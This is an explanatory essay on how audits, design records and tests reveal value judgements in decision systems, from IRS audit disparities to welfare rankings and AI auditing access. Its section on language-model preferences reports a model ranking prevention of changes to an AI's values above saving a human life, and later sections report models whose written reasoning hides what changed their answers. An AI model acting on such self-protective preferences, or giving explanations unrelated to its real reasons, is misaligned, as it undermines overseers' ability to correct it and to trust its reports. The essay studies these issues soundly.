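| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Black claimants made mistakes about children more often, and the researchers suggest this is partly because of how the rules treat unmarried couples. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

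Both the target and the predictions contributed to the disparity. Perfect knowledge of credit overclaims would still have left a gap of 1.08 points, but relying on predictions raised it to 1.75. The researchers suspect that missing data caused the increase, because birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father.

The order problem appears here too. Switching the target changes the gap by about 3 points if the agency has to predict and about 2 if it knows the truth. The problem also affects the study's broader breakdown of the disparity among all taxpayers. Differences in audit rates among credit claimants account for between 32 and 83 per cent of the total, depending on how the researchers divide it.

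The study is limited by its use of substitute models, which it relies on because the actual selection process is confidential. The evidence that they are good substitutes is fairly strong. Public documents describe the programme's aim as finding ineligible credit claims, and the model with that aim produced nearly the same disparity as the real audits.

The IRS had a practical reason for its priority, since auditing a credit claimant's return cost about $370 if it included substantial business income and $23 otherwise. Selecting returns by total underreporting would raise the cost of auditing claimants almost tenfold, though the researchers calculate that the extra underreported tax found would exceed the extra cost. Someone still had to decide whether cheap audits by post were worth their effect on the people audited.

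### What the IRS changed

The IRS commissioner, Werfel, acknowledged the disparity in a letter to a senator in May 2023. In September, the IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings and that it had begun to change how it selected cases. Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024) lists some of the changes, including one to how the IRS uses information about where children live.

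The IRS division that handles most audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53 per cent from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). The division also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots. One looks at business expenses, following up the study's finding about more complex returns.

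Reducing audits doesn't necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had halved both 2014 audit rates, the gap would have fallen from 1.96 percentage points to 0.98, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited. By May 2025, the IRS had reported no results on race from the new model, and TIGTA criticised the agency for having no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

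The agency's measure of success had a similar flaw. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the IRS judged its selection system mainly by how few audits left the tax bill unchanged. When a taxpayer didn't answer the letter, the IRS disallowed the claim and counted the audit as a success. Its own research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The division uses past results to plan new audits, so it could select people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. In January 2025, GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open.

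### Equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Disparities can also differ between models with the same target, past cases and accuracy, because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, not on who suffers them.

Suppose the city trains two models, and each finds 480 errors among the 1,200 claims it flags. Both models flag the same 1,140 claims, but each also flags 60 that the other does not, all with scores close to the threshold. One model relies more on late paperwork, and its 60 claims come from group B. The other relies more on missing signatures, which predict errors equally well, and its 60 come from group A. Each set of 60 includes 20 claims with an error.

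| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Gap | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late paperwork model | 600 (10%) | 600 (15%) | 5 points | 480 |
| Missing signatures model | 660 (11%) | 540 (13.5%) | 2.5 points | 480 |

Training that only maximises accuracy gives no reason to favour either model. Which one it produces may depend on a random starting value or the order of the data. If the developer accepts whichever model comes out first, the city may get a 5-point gap that it could have halved without missing any more errors.

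In practice, alternative models are often slightly less accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine two hiring models, one of which selects workers who are 1 per cent more productive but selects 10 per cent fewer people from minorities. Whether the extra productivity justifies hiring fewer people from minorities is a value judgement that retraining cannot settle.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

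In American discrimination law, the missing signatures model is called a less discriminatory alternative, which is a policy that reduces a disparity while meeting the same business needs.

The idea is hard to define precisely. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) defines it strictly, requiring an alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and to narrow the gap between their error rates. Suppose the current model is wrong about 12 per cent of group A's claims and 18 per cent of group B's. A model with rates of 12 and 16 per cent would qualify, but one with rates of 13 and 15 per cent would not, because group A does slightly worse, even though the gap is smaller and there are fewer mistakes overall. A city might reasonably prefer the second model anyway. The definition is also based on errors, so a model that improves flag rates wouldn't necessarily meet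 it.

The same work provides a statistical test of whether such an alternative exists. The test assumes that the current model can't be improved in this way and checks whether the data contradict this. A positive result shows that the developer could have done better with the inputs it had. A negative result is weaker, because the sample may have been too small to reveal an improvement.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses another difficulty, which is that some outcomes are missing. The city knows whether a claim contained an error only if somebody reviewed it. An alternative model would flag some claims that nobody has checked, so the city can't calculate that model's accuracy from old files alone. Random reviews solve the problem, as they did in the tax study, but they require investigating people the city has no reason to suspect.

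In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) doubt that any purely numerical definition of such an algorithm will work and argue that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. A search through thousands of models can turn up one that looks fair by luck, so whoever runs the search has to check the result on new cases. Laufer and colleagues also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search, but they present evidence that these limits are weak in a formal sense, which makes them a poor reason not to search at all.

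If a developer never searched for alternatives, and an investigator's short search with the developer's own data finds the missing signatures model, the developer can no longer claim that accuracy required a gap of 5 points. It also can't claim that it weighed the alternatives, because it didn't know what they were. This is evidence that the developer paid little attention to the disparity, but not that it wanted one. The investigator should use only the data and methods available at the time, since the developer couldn't have found an alternative that depends on later software.

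If the investigator finds no fairer model, a developer who never searched for one was lucky rather than careful. A developer who searched, found a fairer model and rejected it made a deliberate choice, and the design record should contain the reason.

### Does a traced disparity prove intent or wrongdoing?

A deployer could accept all these calculations and still deny that it did anything wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues would partly agree. They say that comparing a firm's target, inputs or past cases with alternatives can't by itself prove discrimination, because groups may differ in ways that the model records correctly. For example, group B's irregular work might lead to more mistakes on claim forms.

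The objection is right about intent. American constitutional law distinguishes between choosing a practice because of its effect on a group and choosing it in spite of that effect, and the retrained models would produce the same numbers in both cases. Entry 2 suggests that the city acted in spite of the effect, since it lists the expected gap as a drawback and gives other reasons for the target. An investigator who doubted those reasons would need other evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm that claims to have chosen attendance as its target because it values attendance most. The firm's past appraisals and promotions may show that it valued something else.

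The objection is less convincing about wrongdoing, because an organisation can treat people unjustifiably without meaning to harm them. Where it applies, the American doctrine of disparate impact requires an employer to justify a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer's motives. Retraining provides much of the evidence for this kind of argument, because it estimates how much a choice adds to the disparity and the drawbacks of a different choice. For example, we can ask whether cheaper audits justified the difference in audit rates without suspecting the IRS of targeting Black taxpayers.

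Tracing part of a gap to design choices also does not justify the rest. In the city, 1 point remains after both changes. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute what is left after accounting for all three kinds of design choice to disadvantages outside the system. But the city's investigators tried only two changes, and a different set of inputs might have removed more of the gap. Even when a gap reflects real differences in error rates, officials must still decide how many honest people in group B they are willing to investigate. As for the target, the head of benefits now has to say whether finding small corrections and underpayments is worth a gap 2 to 3.33 points wider.

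## Inferring priorities from decisions

Officials don't always say how they weigh competing interests, and some have never thought about it. An investigator can still ask which priorities would make their decisions the best ones available. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews the mathematics of this approach. Inverse optimisation reverses the usual problem of finding the best decision for a given goal and set of limits. It starts with the decision and looks for goals or limits that would make it the best, or close to it. Several goals may fit the same decision, so the investigator often needs other evidence to choose between them.

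### What a threshold implies

The simplest case is the threshold for flagging a claim. Suppose a claim contains an error with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag, which leads the city to investigate a correct claim, and C_FN the cost of a missed error. Assume correct decisions have no cost.

If the city flags the claim, it makes a mistake only if the claim is correct, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

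(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold t that minimises the expected cost. An investigator who knows t can work backwards to the ratio of the costs:

C_FN ÷ C_FP = (1 − t) ÷ t

With a threshold of 0.20, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, so the city acts as if missing an error were four times as bad as investigating a correct claim. The threshold of 0.38 in the city's design record implies a ratio of 1.6. When user M14 lowered the threshold to 0.32, the ratio rose to 2.1.

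A threshold of 0.50 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, which is also a value judgement. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, similarly argue that a developer who trains a model for accuracy has adopted a particular idea of social welfare, in which everyone gains equally from a correct prediction and everyone's gain counts the same.

The calculation only works if the scores are accurate probabilities. If only 20 per cent of the claims that score 0.32 contain an error, the implied ratio is 4 rather than 2.1. The ratio is also an average over small and large errors.

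### When staff capacity sets the threshold

Suppose the city ranks all claims by score and has enough investigators for the top 1,200, the lowest of which scores 0.32. The next year it hires more investigators and investigates the top 2,000, the lowest of which scores 0.20. Someone using the formula would infer that officials now worry about missed errors almost twice as much as before, when only the number of staff had changed.

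The error is to treat a limit as a goal. Chan and colleagues note that research on linear problems generally estimates either the goal or the limits and assumes the other is known. The formula for t assumes the city could investigate as many claims as it liked.

A threshold set by capacity can still provide a lower bound. If the city would have investigated more claims with more staff, it must consider a missed error at least 2.1 times as bad as a false flag. This doesn't follow if managers lowered the threshold to keep investigators busy.

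The run-time log can help show how the threshold is set. If the city flags exactly 1,200 claims every month and the lowest flagged score keeps changing, capacity probably determines the threshold. If the lowest flagged score stays at 0.32 and the number of flags varies, somebody probably picked 0.32 or left it at the supplier's default. Unlike the log, a design record can show whether the value was a deliberate choice or a default.

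### From a ranking to welfare weights

Many decision systems rank people for help instead of flagging them for investigation. Someone examining such a system may want to know its welfare weights, meaning how much weight the decision rule implicitly gives a benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another.

People cannot infer these weights from the ranking alone. A programme that puts poor households first may favour the poor, or it may put them first because they gain most from its help. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) includes a figure in which one ranking fits three opposing sets of weights. The invented numbers below show how this can happen. Suppose a programme ranks households as if helping a poor one were worth twice as much as helping a rich one.

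| Gain to a poor household | Gain to a rich household | Implied weights, poor to rich |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 to 2 |

If poor households gain four times as much, a programme that puts them only twice as high actually favours the rich.

To separate the two explanations, Björkegren and colleagues write the value of helping household *i* as

ΔS_i = w(x_i) × (Σ_j b_j Δv_ij + a)

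Here the household's characteristics, such as its income, are x_i, and its welfare weight is w(x_i). The programme's effect on outcome *j* for that household, for example on how much it can spend, is Δv_ij. The outcome weight b_j is the value of each unit of that effect, and a is the value of receiving the programme regardless of its measured effects.

Analysts first estimate Δv_ij, the programme's effects on each household. This is easiest after a randomised trial, because they can compare similar households with and without the programme and see how the effects vary with, say, family size.

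They then search for the values of w, b and a that best explain the ranking. They allow for some random error, so a household with a higher ΔS usually ranks higher, but not always. For each household, the formula gives the probability that it would come first among itself and all the households ranked below it:

exp(ΔS_i) ÷ the sum of exp(ΔS) over all these households

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole ranking, and the best weights are those that maximize it. Repeating both stages many times with the households randomly reweighted yields confidence intervals that reflect uncertainty about the effects as well as the weights.

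### The exclusion restriction

The full method requires some fact about households that predicts how much they gain but doesn't affect how much their gains count. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without one, an analyst could set every outcome weight to zero, attribute the whole ranking to favouritism towards certain kinds of household, and fit the data just as well.

In their study of a Mexican anti-poverty programme, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, did not affect its welfare weight. But the mix helped to predict gains, so two households with the same income, size and other weighted characteristics could gain different amounts. If the household with the larger gain in consumption tends to rank higher, the ranking seems to reward consumption.

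This assumption about what the programme valued can be wrong. For example, officials might want to help the neediest families and recognise them by a sign that the analyst left out of the welfare weights. If those families also spent more of the money on food, the analyst might conclude that the officials valued food. An analyst who doubts the assumption can fix some of the weights and estimate the rest, for instance by counting everybody's gains equally and estimating the outcome weights.

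The gains also have to vary between people. If everyone gained the same amount, nobody could tell from the ranking whether it rewarded gains or favoured certain people.

### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

The PROGRESA programme began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. In a trial of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998 and the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used the trial to estimate the programme's effects on household consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. On average, it raised consumption by about 16 per cent, and indigenous households gained more than others.

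The table gives the main estimates with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The numbers are logarithms, so zero means no extra priority or weight, and a negative number means less. The last column comes from a 2023 survey that asked 429 Mexican residents whom such a programme should favour.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
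| Indigenous | 0.606 (0.581 to 0.634) | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 0.065 (0.057 to 0.072) |
| Higher income (log) | −0.237 (−0.252 to −0.223) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.071 (−0.270 to 0.129) |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 (0.112 to 0.119) | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 0.015 (−0.018 to 0.048) |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 (−1.263 to −0.850) | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.065 (−0.099 to −0.030) |

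Indigenous households ranked far above otherwise similar households, but their larger gains can explain this without any extra welfare weight. The estimate suggests that their gains counted about 16 per cent less than those of other households. In a simulated ranking that gave every household the same welfare weight, the priority of indigenous households rose from 0.606 to 1.987.

I would not conclude that PROGRESA disfavoured indigenous households.

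The estimate turns positive if consumption is measured in pesos instead of logarithms, which would mean that an extra 100 pesos matters as much to a rich household as to a poor one. It also turns positive if the analyst knows only which households were eligible, not the full ranking. In both cases it remains small compared with the priority in the ranking, so the safer conclusion is that larger gains account for much of that priority.

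Households decide for themselves how to use the money, so each outcome weight measures how much more heavily the ranking counted an outcome than the households did. The weight on consumption was 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19), on a scale where simply receiving the programme counts as 1. Björkegren and colleagues call this paternalism. The weight on a child's sick day was −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56). The ranking therefore shows no clear sign of counting children's health differently from parents, but this doesn't mean that officials ignored it.

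The surveyed residents slightly favoured indigenous households and valued children's health more than they expected parents to. Since the survey took place 24 years after the ranking, it can't show what officials wanted in 1999, but it can show whether a policy matches what residents want now. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that a local charity could run such an audit on a proposed vaccine allocation and take the results to a public hearing.

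PROGRESA's designers classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a score from characteristics that predicted the classification, so nobody had to choose a weight of −0.174. They did this before the trial had shown who gained most. Björkegren and colleagues therefore say only that the weights are *consistent with* the ranking, and accept that officials may have had other values and mistaken beliefs about the effects. The weights would be better evidence of officials' values if the officials had seen the trial results and kept the ranking anyway.

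The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a mistaken investigation costs claimants in group A €150 on average and those in group B €300, because fewer people in group B have savings to cover a suspended payment. The city chose a threshold of 0.32 for both groups and considers missed errors equally bad in both. It therefore acts as if a mistaken investigation did equal harm in both groups, so in effect it counts €1 of harm to group B half as much as €1 of harm to group A. To estimate the real harm, the city could compare claimants it randomly selected for investigation with similar claimants it did not investigate.

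### Language models' choices between pairs

Testers can infer a language model's priorities by making it choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from a gift of a pet parrot to a legal right for AIs to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

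They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and the spreads are 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. A computer looks for the values of μ and σ that best match all the answers.

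The researchers could also calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries by varying the number saved. They found how the utility of saving lives in each country rose with that number, then looked for numbers with equal utility. For GPT-4o, saving about ten American lives had the same utility as saving one Japanese life.

In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs they had held back, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. This is good evidence that the answers are not just noise.

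A more serious objection is that the values depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with five models and 50 outcomes, asking each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three versions.

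The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. This partly supports Mazeika and colleagues, since the models reliably put saving a life above receiving money. But the finer comparisons a city would care about, such as one claimant's hardship against another's, were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the bare question produced its own pattern of answers, often an unusual one, so it is not a neutral baseline.

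Inconsistent choices may also come from several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model can switch between rankings from one run to the next. Suppose a model ranks three applicants in the order Ana, Ben, Cem in a third of its runs, Ben, Cem, Ana in another third, and Cem, Ana, Ben in the rest. The pooled choices then favour Ana over Ben, Ben over Cem, and Cem over Ana, each by two to one. No single set of utilities can reproduce this cycle.

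*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that even a perfectly consistent model might not share the values of the people it is supposed to serve, and advises developers to check models' judgements against those of real people where possible. Asking a model to describe its priorities is no substitute for testing its choices, because several studies reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their priorities differ from their choices.

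Tests that make a model allocate something are closer to a deployer's situation. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models distribute paid work among recipients, some of whom produce higher returns. The benchmark scores each model as (1 − Gini) × return, where the Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 as one recipient gets everything. A Gini of 0.2 with a return of 1.5 scores 1.2, as does a Gini of 0.4 with a return of 2.0. The researchers' choice of formula therefore sets a trade-off between equality and return, and a city that chose a model by its leaderboard rank would adopt that trade-off.

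### When the value belongs to a person

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that people who delegate allocation to a model can't state their preferences for every case in advance, so the model's attitude to risk affects the decisions they leave open. These decisions can imply a priority that no person chose.

The city can partly separate its own priorities from the model's by running the same rubric on several models. If every model treats three missing documents, at two points each, the same as two unexplained cash deposits, at three points each, that weighting comes from the rubric, and the city can attribute it to whoever wrote or approved the rubric. If one model also penalizes irregular shifts, which the rubric doesn't mention, the city can conclude only that this model does so under those instructions.

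The choice of model can greatly affect scores even when the rubric is detailed. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same rubric for rating how exposed work tasks are to AI. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 per cent. Someone who saw only one model's scores could easily have attributed them to the rubric's author.

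Attributing a value to the model's developer takes more evidence. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium reran the exchange-rate test on newer models and found that only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally. Arctotherium believes this was deliberate. It may have been, but the same choices could be an accidental result of training. Much better evidence would be a written instruction to staff in the training guidelines to aim for equal treatment, or a dated decision to retrain a model that had failed such a test.

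A deployer can also become responsible for a priority that it didn't choose. If the city's tests in May show that the model marks down claimants who work irregular shifts, and the head of benefits reads the results and leaves the model unchanged, the city has accepted that penalty from then on. Its decisions before May don't show that anyone at the city wanted to penalise these claimants, though they could fairly ask why nobody had tested the model sooner.

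## What records and tests cannot show about an opaque model

Even if the city keeps honest design records and a complete log, and tests the system on enough cases, it won't be able to answer every question about the model.

### Different rules can produce the same results

A tester who sees only outputs has to guess the rule behind them, and more than one rule usually fits. Suppose a supplier keeps its model secret, and a tester submits claims to find out what triggers a flag. The results might fit a rule that flags anyone whose income changed at least three times in the past year, but they might also fit a rule that flags anyone who had at least three employers.

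| Claim | Changes of income | Employers | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 0 | 1 | No flag | No flag |
| Tested | 2 | 2 | No flag | No flag |
| Tested | 3 | 3 | Flag | Flag |
| Tested | 5 | 4 | Flag | Flag |
| Not tested | 4 | 1 | Flag | No flag |

The rules give the same result for every tested claim because the invented claimants with many changes of income also had many employers. They give different results for a hospital cleaner with one employer and irregular shifts. They also suggest different value judgements. Someone who chose rule 1 may have worried about miscalculated income, while someone who chose rule 2 may have distrusted people with several jobs.

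The tester can separate these two rules by submitting the cleaner's claim, but has to think of it first, and other rules will remain. If a claim consisted of ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,024 possible claims. After testing 1,000, the tester would have 24 left, and the system could treat each of those either way. That leaves 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, rules that fit every result. Most would be absurd, and the tester could reasonably bet on a simple one, but only by assuming something about how people build such systems. Real claims contain far more than ten facts, so nobody can test every combination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a finite number of queries can't guarantee how a system will behave unless the tester assumes something more about it.

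Examining the system's internal workings would show which rule it follows, but not why anyone chose that rule. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs is an example.

Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, thinks critics of black-box testing ask too much of an audit. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues on her blog, mathbabe, she argues that auditors should determine whether something is going wrong and leave the causes to the engineers who fix it. Auditors who also sold repairs would have an incentive to find problems. She uses all the historical decisions she can get instead of invented cases, so she sees how the system treated actual people.

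This is a good reply for past treatment. Every rule that fits the city's past decisions gives the same flag rates for those decisions, so the tester can establish that the system flagged group B more often without knowing which rule is correct. It is harder to know whether future claims will resemble past ones. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. O'Neil answers that the reasoning doesn't matter if the system passes a range of such tests *consistently*. But if a warehouse with irregular shifts opens in the city, rule 1 may flag hundreds of its workers and rule 2 hardly any, and the past decisions may not show which outcome to expect. Her approach also leaves open who made which value judgement, but she doesn't regard that as a question for auditors.

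### What each kind of access permits

More access narrows the possibilities. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

| Access | What the investigator can reach | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Running test cases, comparing groups, and searching by trial and error for inputs that make the system fail |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer | The same tests, with that information to guide the search |
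| White-box | The weights, the intermediate calculations (called activations) and the ability to train the model further | Faster searches for failures, study of what the model represents internally, and extra training that may bring out hidden abilities |
| Documentation, which they call "outside-the-box" | Code, training data, methods, details of deployment and the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to a dataset or a decision, and checking how the developer responded to problems it found |

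*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, but that documentation is separate. An investigator could have all of a model's weights but no documents explaining why its developers built it that way.

Documentation is the most useful kind of access for finding value judgements. Casper and colleagues note that it can reveal why developers preferred one design to another. If the developer's own tests had found a penalty for irregular shifts before release, outsiders could learn this only from an internal report or an employee. However, documents describe the system as its developers understood it, which may differ from the system they built. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular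 system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends starting from a specific claim about the system and judging it against all the available evidence, including logs, development records and test results.

The people with the strongest reasons to investigate often have the least access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys another company's model typically has the logs, prompts and configuration, but not the weights or training data. Unless the company cooperates, a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only the inputs, the outputs and whatever else is visible from outside. The paper calls the deployer's position "grey-box", but Casper and colleagues use the term slightly differently, so a report should list what its testers could see. The developer's own staff have the deepest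 access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users and outside researchers often notice behaviour that controlled tests don't bring out.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers, through an interface that never releases the weights, though they admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules, so secrecy is a weak reason for refusing all access.

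### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

The largest AI companies gave some evaluators much closer access in 2026. These evaluators study model safety and the companies' own practices rather than benefit decisions, but their experience shows what more access can achieve.

In June, the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, along with answers to a questionnaire and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

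Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement in October that gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain narrow categories of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a parliamentary committee in London asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and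 could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

An evaluator's access doesn't help outsiders much if they can't see the evidence, though METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on that information. METR writes that even with access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

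OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people it hadn't approved in advance.

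Von Arx's complaint matters for design choices because employees can tell an investigator about options that were never written down. Few cities could get this kind of access from a large developer. But a city could write into its contracts that an outside evaluator may always disclose that the city or its supplier withheld something, and whether the evaluator's conclusions depend on it.

### Behaviour that nobody chose

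Suppose the city's language model gives lower scores to claimants who work irregular shifts, although neither the instructions nor the rubric mentions shifts. The city can record why it bought the model, which tests it ran and what instructions it wrote, but not how this penalty arose, because that happened while another company was training the model on data the city has never seen.

The developer may not know either. It trained the model for general use on a huge amount of text, and probably nobody there discussed shift workers who claim benefits. Its documents might still contain clues. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that uses data from an unrepresentative group of people. The system may then pick up that group's social biases, though nobody chose them. They also describe audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and abusive material earlier users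 had overlooked.

People are responsible in different ways for a choice, a foreseeable side effect and an accident. The rubric's two points for a missing document are a choice, and whoever wrote or approved that number should be able to give claimants a reason for it.

The penalty for shift workers is probably an unintended but foreseeable side effect. The city set the model to look for claims that seem inconsistent, and a welfare rights adviser could have predicted how that would affect people whose pay varies from week to week. The city should answer for failing to ask one or to test the model, even if nobody there had anything against shift workers.

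Suppose the model gives higher scores to claims with payslips from one brand of payroll software, because the layout happens to resemble that of forged documents in its training data. No adviser would have predicted this and no ordinary test would have found it, so it would be unfair to blame the city for not knowing. The city still has to correct the decisions and compensate the claimants, because it decided to use the model and they had no say in that.

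Kroll distrusts the claim that a system's effects were unforeseeable, because it excuses failures in advance. We hold doctors to a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome. He also notes that some people are better placed than others to foresee an effect. Journalism scholars, for instance, may have found it much more obvious than programmers did that fake news would spread on social media. If the city consulted only programmers, it can't call the shift penalty an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

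Kroll goes too far when he writes that designers consider the behaviours of any human artefact while they build it. This is more plausible for software with one task than for a general model that customers use for thousands of different tasks. But the city still decided that the model was good enough for benefit claims, and it can record that decision in full, including the tests it skipped and what it didn't know about how the model was trained.

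One way to judge whether the city should have found a problem is to compare the cost of looking with the expected harm, as the American judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence cases in 1947. Suppose a paired test of shift patterns would have cost €500 and would reliably have found any penalty. Suppose also that there was a 10 per cent chance of a penalty that would put 300 honest claimants through an investigation, at a cost to each of €150. The expected harm was

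0.10 × 300 × €150 = €4,500

so it was careless to skip the test. The 10 per cent is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The test would have been worth its cost at any probability above about 1.1 per cent.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The city could ask the model why it flagged a claim, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but either explanation could be convincing and still have little to do with what produced the result. Kroll points out that a computer system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and automation bias makes people more likely to believe it.

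Researchers can measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

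Both models are old, and exam questions differ from benefit claims. But Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests were closer to the city's situation. In those tests, the reasoning never mentioned race or sex when either had reversed a decision.

The city can run a similar check on its own system by submitting two versions of a claim several times each, one with regular shifts and one with irregular shifts. Suppose the paperwork is late in both versions, but the model consistently flags only the irregular one and gives late paperwork as the reason. Late paperwork can't by itself explain the difference.

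People's explanations aren't very reliable either. Kleinberg and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people may not know why they made a choice and often construct their reasons afterwards. This research is a fair reply to anyone who compares the model with an ideal official, and it also suggests treating a model's reasons much like an official's. If the model writes that shift workers tend to hide income, the city should investigate, but shift work may affect the result even if the model never mentions it.

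Interpretability researchers try to understand a model by studying its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was not how it had reached the answer. Their tracing technique gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

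Investigators can also change a model's internal calculations and see how its decisions change. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the models' activations that corresponded to race and sex, and removed them while the models assessed job candidates. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and were usually under 1. This is much better evidence that those patterns had been affecting decisions than a written explanation would be.

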